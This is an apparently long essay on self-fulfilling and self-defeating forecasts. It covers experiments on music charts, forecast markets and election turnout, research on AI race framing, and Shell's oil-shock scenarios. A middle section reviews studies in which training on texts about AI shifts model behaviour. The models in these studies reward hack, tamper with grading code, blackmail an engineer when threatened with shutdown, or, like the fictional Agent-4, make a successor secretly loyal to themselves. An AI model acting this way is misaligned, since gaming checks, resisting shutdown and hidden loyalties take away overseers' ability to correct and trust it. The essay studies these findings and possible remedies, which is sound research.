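*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested Merton's idea on 12,207 visitors to a music website. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, download the ones they liked and see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Once real differences in popularity had built up, Salganik and Watts swapped the counts, so that the most popular song showed the count of the least popular, the second most popular showed that of the second least popular, and so on. From then on, they added each new download to the false totals.

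For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs, which started at the bottom of the inverted chart, gradually recovered, so the chart as a whole did not come true. Even so, the false chart reduced total downloads and weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity.

The best songs could recover in the charts because visitors could listen to them. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this can work. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but if enough others choose what is best, their choices encourage more people to do the same, and the better option may eventually take the lead. This requires that people can judge the options for themselves. Readers of an AI scenario cannot see what 2030 is like before deciding whether to believe it, so a mistaken expectation about AI may last longer than a song's undeserved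 place in the charts.

Salganik and Watts call their results "partial and speculative". Their visitors also had very little at stake, and the false information was about what other people had already done, not about the future.

### Markets made of forecasts

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports on laboratory markets in which participants only forecast prices. In each market, six people predicted the next price of an imaginary good, and a computer calculated the actual price from the average of their predictions. More accurate forecasters earned more money. The working-paper version, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes 13 of these markets, with 78 participants.

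Some of the markets imitated trade in a commodity. If farmers expect a high price they grow more, and the extra supply pushes the price down. Others imitated a speculative asset, where investors who expect a high price buy, which pushes the price up. Kirchkamp, in a discussion of the paper, sets out the two rules. If P is the average forecast, then apart from a small random disturbance

commodity price = (20/21)(123 − P)

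asset price = (20/21)(3 + P).

Both rules have a single fixed point, at 60. The k used earlier for AI forecasts is about −0.95 in the commodity market and +0.95 in the asset market.

If everyone predicted the previous price, the two markets would be equally stable, with the price's distance from 60 shrinking by one twenty-first each round. With real participants, however, commodity prices quickly converged on 60, while asset prices fluctuated widely and could stay away from 60 for a long time. Later laboratory markets produced bubbles in groups of up to 100, so the instability is not limited to groups of six.

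The reason is that people learn more from their mistakes in the commodity market than in the asset market. Suppose the average forecast is 70. In the commodity market the price is then about 50.5, and a typical forecaster is wrong by almost 20. In the asset market the price is about 69.5, and the same forecast is wrong by only half a point. In general, a forecast's error is its distance from the fixed point multiplied by (1 − k). When k is close to 1, a forecast can be far from the fixed point and still be almost right. Participants then earn good money by agreeing with each other and have little reason to change their minds.

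The same could happen with AI timelines. If a short timeline attracts so much investment that k is close to 1, whatever date forecasters agree on will turn out roughly right. Their good track record would be weak evidence that they understood the technology. If k is negative, because short timelines lead people to slow AI down, forecasters should discover their mistakes sooner, though not as quickly as participants in the laboratory experiments, who saw a new price every round.

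Nobody has measured k for AI, and it may be well below 0.95. It may also depend on how far ahead people look. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, shows in a model of asset prices that the feedback from expectations is weaker when people forecast over longer horizons. The laboratory results fitted the model, with instability appearing in the short-horizon markets. On that evidence, a forecast about the next year of AI should move share prices more than one about the next decade.

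### Election forecasts and turnout

In 1954, Herbert Simon described the problem of an election poll that changes the vote. Forecasts such as "an 87 per cent chance of winning" raise a modern version of it. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two main experiments on these forecasts.

In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race and saw a projection of their preferred candidate's share of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning, or both. A projected vote share of 55 per cent corresponded to an 87 per cent chance of winning. People who saw the 55 per cent figure expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, while people who saw the 87 per cent figure expected 64.6 per cent. Nearly 9 per cent of those who saw only the chance of winning repeated that number, or one close to it, when estimating the vote share.

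This experiment provides little evidence about turnout, since about 93 per cent of respondents in every group said they would vote. Respondents gave up nothing by saying this, so Westwood and colleagues then ran a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to a team in each of five simulated elections. A vote cost $1 and improved the team's chances of winning. Members of the winning team gained $2 and members of the losing team lost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, each player saw a randomly chosen forecast.

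Players voted less as the forecast moved away from even odds. A forecast 20 percentage points from even reduced voting by 3.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points from even reduced it by 6.9 points. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

A forecast that lowers turnout can be self-defeating if it mainly reaches the leader's supporters. If turnout falls equally on both sides, the same candidate wins, and in the game Westwood and colleagues found no sign that likely winners and likely losers reacted differently. But suppose 51 per cent of the electorate prefers one candidate and 49 per cent the other, and 60 per cent of each side normally votes. If turnout drops by 3.4 points on the leading side only, the leader loses by about 1 per cent of the votes cast. Westwood and colleagues suspect that something like this may have hurt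 Hillary Clinton in 2016. Forecast websites had a mostly left-leaning audience, forecasters gave her a 70 to 99 per cent chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 per cent and Wisconsin by 0.8 per cent.

The dispute is over whether people behave this way in real elections. FiveThirtyEight, the best-known forecasting site, criticised an early version of the work on its podcast. The three researchers replied in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, conceding that they could not "definitively say" whether forecasts had decided the 2016 election. A statistics blog returned to the question in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020).

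The real-world evidence that Westwood and colleagues review is mixed. Turnout was 12 points lower in French overseas territories that voted after exit polls were out, but an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast published weeks earlier. In American field experiments, phone calls saying a race was close raised turnout, while postcards with the same message had no detectable effect, perhaps because many people never read them. Americans who expect one candidate to win easily are about 2.5 per cent less likely to vote, but this may be because people with little interest in politics are more likely both to expect a landslide and to stay at home. A forecast probably can discourage some voters, but the size of the effect in a real election is uncertain, and the game's 3.4 points is a poor estimate of it.

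### AI race framing, timelines and scenarios

Experiments with texts about AI are fewer, and most have found small effects or none. The most direct test of race framing is still a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Centre for the Governance of AI, in which some respondents read one of three short news articles. One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on the common good of humanity. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 per cent. The other two had no clear effect, and none of the three clearly changed support for cooperation with China.

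Everyone in the survey, including the comparison group, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore compared arguments about what to do in a race and could not show the effect of announcing one, so its results do not establish that race framing is harmless. The warning also worked with Musk's name on it but not with Hawking's, which suggests that the result depends on small details of the message or was partly luck.

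*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an experiment in which Chinese internet users who read about the AI contest with the United States, or about American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, became more willing to share their data with private companies. The effect was concentrated among men and people with university degrees, and nationalism was the likely reason. AI companies need data, so the race framing made people more willing to contribute to a race. However, what people say about sharing their data is weak evidence of what a government would do.

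In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read a forecast that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried or raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but did not change the policies they wanted. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, an article about the study from Menon's university, UC Merced, adds that some readers moved their own estimates of when automation would come slightly earlier. So people can accept part of a forecast and still see no reason to act on it. The survey, conducted in March 2024, asked about jobs, so it does not show whether a short timeline makes people want to beat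 China in AI.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small pilot in which 42 members of a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. Some of them first had to imagine being the US president, with advisers recommending an immediate military strike because a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly. In this group, 38 per cent authorised the strike, yet the group gave higher estimates than the comparison group for all four kinds of cooperation. Its average estimate for a mutual pause in AI development was 19 per cent, against 13 per cent in the comparison group. The combined result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a later study with a similar scenario found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation.

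*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to testing how a published AI plan affects expert readers. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and gave each a text that took less than five minutes to read. A randomly chosen group read an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*. Others read the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse. Concern about AI risk rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the very different texts had similar effects.

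Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the study could have missed any effect that wasn't large. The survey also asked mainly about the dangers of AI. It didn't ask about China or whether to race, the subjects on which *Situational Awareness* most sought to change readers' views. Some experts resisted what they read. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph.

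In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a private risk capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants' appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also led to unsafe development. This makes it plausible that a published scenario would influence a government more by convincing it that it is behind than by changing its view of the danger. But participants could see their opponent's moves and did not have to infer them from a text.

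Framing may affect how people answer polls about AI. In 2025 RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported that 37 per cent of Americans gave US leadership in AI the highest possible score for importance. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported that most voters, when asked to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The polls differed in their respondents, questions and dates, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

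No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read a full plan such as *AI 2027* or *AI 2040* and compared their support for racing, regulation or cooperation with that of people who had not read it. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* helped shape the scenario but did not test its effect on readers.

An experiment on how people respond to published expectations would not be difficult to design, though recruiting ministers for it would be harder. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) already uses a suitable design, in which people answer questions, read a packet of material about AI and answer again. Researchers could also measure actions as well as opinions, as Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did by recording signatures on real online petitions in a survey experiment with 11,418 people in three countries.

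### From ordinary participants to powerful readers

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to a handful of powerful readers. If a forecast lowers each of a million voters' chance of voting by 3 percentage points, about 30,000 fewer people vote. If it lowers one president's chance of signing a treaty by the same amount, the decision usually stays the same, but occasionally a treaty that would have been signed is not. An experimental average cannot show which of these will happen, and there will be only one actual decision to check it against.

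Unlike a voter in a large election, a president can do much to affect whether an AI race happens, but knowing this may not make the president respond differently to a prediction that the race is inevitable. Westwood and colleagues repeated the election game with 662 people in groups of 4 to 21, where a single vote could easily be decisive, and players still voted less when the forecast was lopsided. They seemed to rely on the forecast without working out how much their own vote could change the result.

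Players who did well on a test of probability reacted to the forecasts much as the others did. Professional traders may be just as susceptible. On election night in 2018, a fault in FiveThirtyEight's live model briefly gave Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Republicans' odds on a betting market rose above 50 per cent, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Westwood and colleagues take this as a reaction to the forecast, since little else was happening at the time. But this is a single episode, and some traders may have misread the same early vote counts that caused the model's error.

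Knowing the subject protects people from being swayed by what they read better than numeracy does. People who already have a detailed view of AI can compare a new text with what they know, which may be why Field's experts changed their views so little. A head of government usually has experienced advisers but little detailed knowledge of AI. Heads of government may therefore be easier to influence than either the experts or the public, who have less reason to act on what they read, though no experiment has tested this.

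The survey experiments also leave out most of what made scenarios dangerous in the assurance game. Participants read and answered alone, and nobody's best answer depended on what a rival had read. The laboratory asset markets come closer, because people did well by predicting what others would predict, and those were the markets where mistaken expectations lasted. The weak survey results are therefore good evidence that a short text rarely changes private opinions about AI policy, but they do little to rule out that a famous text could start a race.

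The evidence about officials is only anecdotal. Westwood and colleagues give two examples from 2016. The Obama administration's confidence that Clinton would win was reportedly one reason for its muted response to Russian interference in the election. FBI director James Comey later said he had been certain she would win when he told Congress he was reopening the investigation into her emails. Both accounts came out afterwards, when the people involved had decisions to defend. If the accounts are accurate and those decisions lost Clinton votes, then officials' confidence that she would win contributed to her defeat, regardless of any effect on turnout.

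## Experiments on AI models trained on texts about AI

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes AI plans, arguments about those plans and a great deal of science fiction. In *AI 2027*, for example, an AI called Agent-4 works on making its successor loyal to Agent-4. If training on such passages makes a model more likely to behave like Agent-4, a warning could help cause the behavior it describes, even if no person acted on it.

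The proposed mechanism starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. To do this well, it must learn how different kinds of character tend to behave. In fiction, for example, butlers are discreet, and computers in charge of spaceships sometimes turn on the crew. In post-training, developers train the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant that they describe as an AI. Post-training cannot cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. This can happen without the model believing any forecast, whereas the depositors in Merton's bank had to believe the rumour.

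Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts online as TurnTrout, gave the hypothesis its usual name, self-fulfilling misalignment. (A misaligned model pursues ends its developers and users do not want.) Turner argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model trained to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. Part of the evidence came from influence functions, which estimate which training texts did most to produce a given output. When a model wrote that it would prefer to keep running, the most influential text was a script involving HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A commenter, Bronson Schoen, pointed out that the second most influential text was about a man too exhausted to crawl away from a snake, which suggests that models can also learn about self-preservation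 from stories with no AI in them.

Another commenter quoted Anthropic's report on Claude 4. An early version of the model sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a chicken company that Anthropic's researchers had invented for a paper on deceptive AI. So safety research does affect what models write. But repeating a detail from a paper is very different from adopting the goals it describes, and Turner later told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

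### Documents about cheating

Anthropic had already run a preliminary test, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Hu, Wright and colleagues took pretrained models and trained them further on invented documents about Claude. One set described Claude as often engaging in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways that violate the intent of the task, and the other described Claude as never doing so. Both sets discussed the behaviour without giving examples of it.

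In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent and the second lowered it to 3.5 per cent. In a smaller model, Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent and the second lowered it to 2.9 per cent. One other model showed no increase, and the researchers could not explain why. The most blatant cheating, in which a model tried to tamper with the code that marked its work, remained very rare. Haiku attempted it in 0.09 per cent of cases after training on the first set, compared with 0.02 per cent without the documents.

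Realistic post-training brought the tampering back to about zero but left slight increases in milder reward hacking, some small enough to be chance. In a further experiment, however, Hu and colleagues put models that focused very little on reward after post-training into an artificial setting that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, and those that had earlier trained on documents about Claude cheating ended up substantially more focused on reward. A test given straight after post-training could therefore miss an effect that appears later.

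The experiment's two sets of text contained 92 million and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more on one subject than training data would normally contain in one place.

### Pretraining with good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test that trained models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model got the ordinary mixture. For another, a keyword filter removed most writing about AI, which was about 9 per cent of the web text. Two more got the ordinary mixture plus invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents included research papers, news stories,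 textbook chapters and science fiction.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. An AI model wrote them from published writing on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. Its Agent-4 passage became a question about whether to make a successor loyal to its developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

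Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in a short extra stage at the end, using about a tenth as many. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the questions that the documents covered, and in the last column the model also had an instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Training text | Covered questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
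|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Good AIs added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because guessing between two options would score 50 per cent and the added documents made no difference on the textbook questions. The result of adding documents late is stronger evidence, because the model then scored well above 50 per cent on both kinds of question. The filtered model's result also supports the hypothesis. If removing text about AI had only left the model ignorant, its score should have moved towards 50 per cent, but it fell to 31.

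After post-training, the model that had been trained on examples of bad AIs throughout its earlier training behaved better than the model trained on the ordinary mixture. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The harm survived only when the bad examples came late. The same stories about dangerous AI could therefore be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on when a developer uses them.

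The benefit of the good examples lasted better, at 9 per cent against 34 with the instruction. According to a forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless material also undoes some of the effect of post-training, so models drift back towards their earlier rates.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to commercial systems. The models were small, and each condition had only one training run because of the cost. Post-training left out reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use heavily to strengthen behaviour that earns a reward. In the same study, OLMo 3, an open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 15 per cent of the time after its full training, which included none of the invented documents. That is close to the 13 per cent for the model given texts about good AIs throughout training. A developer can therefore reach a low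 rate without adding such texts, although OLMo 3 differed in other ways too, so post-training alone may not explain its result.

The test questions also resembled the training documents. Even the textbook questions used the same format and dealt with similar dangers. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction with a broader view of good AIs, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, the training was much less effective. They suggest this was because much of the fiction was plot and scenery, or because the models were too small to apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes decisions.

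### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). It compared a model trained on 340 million tokens about good AIs, another trained on the same number about bad AIs, and a third trained on no extra documents. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. They received no safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

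On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in that study. The order did not hold in more realistic conversations. There, the models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the comparison model, and the model trained on documents about bad AIs did best on one test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models acted on their own, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

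OpenAI tentatively suggests that the documents made the subject of alignment more prominent in the model, however the AIs in them behaved. If so, training a model on warnings about AI might even help it. The effect failed to replicate where it matters most, but this result covers only one model and one collection of documents, which the original researchers had written to answer a narrow question.

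Anthropic's results were more favourable. In 2025 it had reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer when they were placed in a fictional company and threatened with shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with nothing about acting independently. The paper concluded that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

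Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories in which AIs behave admirably and the narrator explains why. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers think the bad expectations most likely came from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without it. The success of the good stories does not prove that bad ones caused the problem.

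The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the blackmail test, and attributed this to a new dataset of stories about fictional AIs. That somewhat overstates the stories' effect, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 directly on situations built like the test. Sonnet 4.5, which had the same training, scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues also got a rate close to zero from 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Post-training may therefore have a larger effect with less text, though the models in the two experiments differed.

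### How easily later training overrides a text

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) investigated when the effect breaks down, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter based on fairness, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both principles gave the same answer.

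When the principles later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the practice stage with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, replaced by ones in which the cheapest crew won, and the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so asking a model about its values would not have revealed the change.

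The documents also had much less effect when reinforcement learning replaced practice on worked examples. In models without a reasoning stage, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points with worked examples but only 8 with reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues did most of this work in one invented setting, mostly with one run per condition, and they acknowledge that frontier companies may have better methods.

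This fragility makes writing about good AIs a less promising way to make AI safe, but it also suggests that warnings about AI may do less harm. If 164 examples can override 190 million tokens about a charter, ordinary post-training can probably override much pessimistic writing about AI too. The exceptions would be situations that post-training does not cover, as Anthropic found with blackmail.

No experiment has shown that a single published plan changes a model's behaviour, and the experiments used far more text than one plan contains. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens to the web text, equal to 50,000 copies of a 100,000-token scenario. Anthropic saw a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, equal to only 140 copies, but it concentrated them after pretraining, whereas a published scenario is scattered among trillions of other tokens. People also write summaries,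 reviews and arguments about a famous scenario, which increases its share of the training data. A plausible danger is the combined effect of thousands of similar texts, to which any one author contributes very little.

### Filtering, adding and labelling

Filtering writing about misaligned AI out of the training data helped in the 2026 pretraining study, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both lowered the rate of misaligned choices to 4 per cent before post-training, but after post-training, filtering had little extra benefit. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* objected that a model that knew nothing about reward hacking might become more misaligned if it was later rewarded for cheating. The researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering. A model that knows nothing about how AI can go wrong would also be a poor assistant for safety research and a poor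 adviser to officials.

Filtering may also miss texts that change a model's character. In 2026, the AI researcher Owain Evans described to the podcast host Qureshi a model trained on harmless facts about an unnamed person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. A filter that checks each example separately for dangerous content would have passed them all.

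Adding good examples takes less work, since developers don't have to search all their data. In the pretraining study, it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. It seems to work best when later training reinforces the same lesson. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents explaining its intended behaviour and then on examples of that behaviour. This worked better than training on the examples alone at every scale from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The method works for any set of values, though, so someone still has to choose good ones.

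A third option is labelling, which leaves the warnings in the data but teaches the model that they describe someone else. Tice and colleagues tried a version of this with 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified by a special symbol. When prompted to act as that character, the model made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on the ordinary mixture, though training on ordinary good examples worked far better. A commenter on TurnTrout's post worried that a trick that turned such a character into its opposite would bring out all the bad behaviour at once. Labels that only deny a story may also fail. Baines and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn a claim from a document and miss the negation.

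None of these remedies restricts public discussion, but *Consider keeping your threat models private*, an Effective Altruism Forum post prompted by Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, advises against publicly discussing AI threats that are highly novel, non-obvious or especially catastrophic. It supports openness about the rest. Even this limited secrecy would have a drawback, because the people who could prevent an unfamiliar danger are often not the people who first think of it. Authors would still have to weigh that drawback when deciding what to share with other people, but a company can keep a text from its own models by removing it from their training data, while leaving it available to everyone else.

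Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, asked Turner to make this point prominently. Turner at first thought it too defensive, but then added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", in which he argued that self-censorship would probably have too little effect to matter among trillions of tokens. Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that silence would make sense only if human writing were safe to train on apart from its warnings about AI. If other writing can also produce misaligned models, people need the warnings to find that out. Even if only the warnings were unsafe, Randall argued, silence would come too late, because fiction about dangerous AI, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), already exists.

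## What Shell's scenarios show

Researchers can't run randomized experiments on how powerful people respond to scenarios, but a few historical cases show what happened when such people read one. The best known comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners began experimenting with scenarios in 1967. They first wrote for Shell's own managers, but later readers included governments, oil producers and the public, so the scenarios could have changed the oil market as well as the company.

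### How Shell's planners expected the oil shock

In the 1960s Shell used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed steady growth. Some of its planners doubted that growth could continue. Two of these planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in a 1967 scenario exercise under the former nuclear scientist Herman Kahn at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, according to the historian Jenny Andersson. Her article *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) draws on the planners' archive in Oxford.

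*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the first of two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, describes four scenarios that Wack's team at Shell wrote in 1971. They varied obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that oil-producing states would charge. Each was plausible, but top managers could find nothing in them to act on. The team then studied the people who would decide how much oil to sell.

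Shell's planners considered what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years, while companies found oil there faster than they pumped it, and then shrink. After that, Iran would do better to raise prices, and perhaps pump less, than to keep increasing production. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend much more money. Oil companies wanted it to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would have left its government with huge bank deposits losing value to inflation. Indonesia needed money but had too little oil. No country had both enough oil to meet the expected growth in demand and a good reason to sell it.

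In September 1972 the team showed top managers six scenarios in two groups. In one group, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate prices. In the other, the world got enough oil, which the team included largely to show how unlikely that was. One of these scenarios required three "miracles". First, explorers would have to find large reserves in every oil region at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30 per cent for each region, so the chance of success in even three independent regions was less than 3 per cent. Second, producers would have to pump as much as consumers wanted. Third, there could be no wars, accidents or surges in demand, because no spare capacity would remain.

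The disruption came two years early, in October 1973. During the Arab-Israeli war, Arab producers cut output and stopped selling to some countries, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

### Changing the managers' picture of the world

No more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios. This shocked Wack, who concluded that an accurate description was not enough. He argued that managers act on a mental picture of their business built up from experience, so a manager who expects steady growth will keep ordering refineries and tankers. Unless the planners changed that picture, "our scenarios would be like water on a stone". Wack also admitted that the six scenarios he presented in 1972 were far too many. His second article opens with his telling a well-known futurist that a set of six scenarios was beautifully written but "impenetrable".

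In 1973 the team dropped the scenarios with plentiful oil and told managers that Shell was like a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. It warned exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their drilling concessions, and refining and marketing managers that theirs was about to become a slow-growing industry. For managers who still hoped for more time, the team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years later, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

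The 1973 scenarios were meant to change Shell, and the oil price did not depend on whether Shell's managers believed them. In the earlier formula, k was close to zero, so the scenarios could be accurate without the complications that arise when readers control the outcome.

### Whether the scenarios helped Shell

In a booklet marking 40 years of scenarios, Shell (2013) traced its reputation for using them in business strategy to 1973. The evidence that the scenarios gave Shell an advantage is weaker than its reputation suggests, and much of it comes from Wack, who ran the team and wrote about it 12 years later. By his own account, the 1973 oil embargo convinced the managers who still had doubts. Managers at other oil companies could learn from the embargo too.

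Shell also had little time to act. Wack says a new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service, so a warning delivered in September 1972 could have changed very few of the refineries and tankers Shell was using 13 months later. The warning could have stopped new orders and prepared people mentally. Wack says Shell helped its national companies adapt by giving them more independence, but Shell was already less centralised than its main rivals, so this may have been an existing tendency.

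Andersson notes that BP, in a 1967 study, also expected the producers' organisation, OPEC, to restrict supply. The former Shell planners Wilkinson and Kupers write in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's first oil-price scenarios had reached senior executives by mid-1971, around the time Wack arrived from Shell's French company. They add that Shell's method was never really about prediction.

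Comparing Shell with other companies would be better evidence, and the editors' introduction to Wack's first article includes such a comparison. When war broke out between Iran and Iraq, other oil companies built up stocks, while Shell sold its surplus in 1981 before prices collapsed. This difference is what one would expect if the scenarios had worked. But it is a single success, picked out afterwards, and Shell differed from its rivals in other ways. Vecchiato has studied over a longer period how scenarios affected the beliefs and investments of Shell's managers, but a study of one company cannot show how it would have done without scenarios.

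Scenario planning did not prevent some of Shell's failures. The magazine strategy+business cites costly investments that went wrong and the Brent Spar affair of 1995, when Shell's plan to sink an old oil-storage platform in the Atlantic led to a consumer boycott. It adds that most companies find it hard to turn scenarios into decisions. *Scenarios over 50 years* (2022), a review by someone who worked with energy scenarios throughout that period, also calls the record of their use mixed. The scenarios probably helped some of Shell's managers react faster in 1973, but nobody has shown that this made much difference to its profits.

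### Readers outside the company

Shell's managers responded to the 1972 scenarios partly by deciding to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Wack's team gave them presentations on how an oil disruption would affect their inflation and balance of payments. If the governments had then stockpiled oil or cut consumption, the warning could have been partly self-defeating. But Wack concluded from the discussions that they would react only after a disruption. They founded the International Energy Agency, which coordinates emergency oil stocks, in 1974.

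The timing makes it unlikely that the scenarios helped to cause the shock. Producers might have demanded much higher prices with more confidence if they had learned that a major oil company expected them. But in February 1972, seven months before Wack's presentation, the Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, was already saying that oil left in the ground would be more profitable than money in the bank. Shell had circulated some oil-price scenarios internally by then, but there is no evidence that Yamani saw them, and he could tell without Shell's help that inflation was eroding his country's savings. Shell's understanding of the producers' interests is good evidence of its foresight, but it does not show that Shell influenced them.

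Andersson argues that influence nevertheless became a main purpose of the scenarios. Western oil companies had once relied on colonial power to protect their concessions, but by the late 1960s they no longer could. They also faced two groups who said that oil was running short: OPEC, which wanted the price to reflect this, and environmentalists, especially after *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome. Both groups made government control of the industry more likely. Andersson thinks Shell responded with attractive pictures of a future without such limits, in which multinational companies served the common good.

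Shell followed the pattern of the Hudson exercise, contrasting a "Belle Epoque" of free trade and steady growth with a "world of internal contradictions" in which governments took control and the big oil companies declined and died. Andersson finds the same contrast between a harmonious market and a chaotic state in the later scenarios. Pairing the futures this way amounts to recommending the market, even if the planners present both as merely possible.

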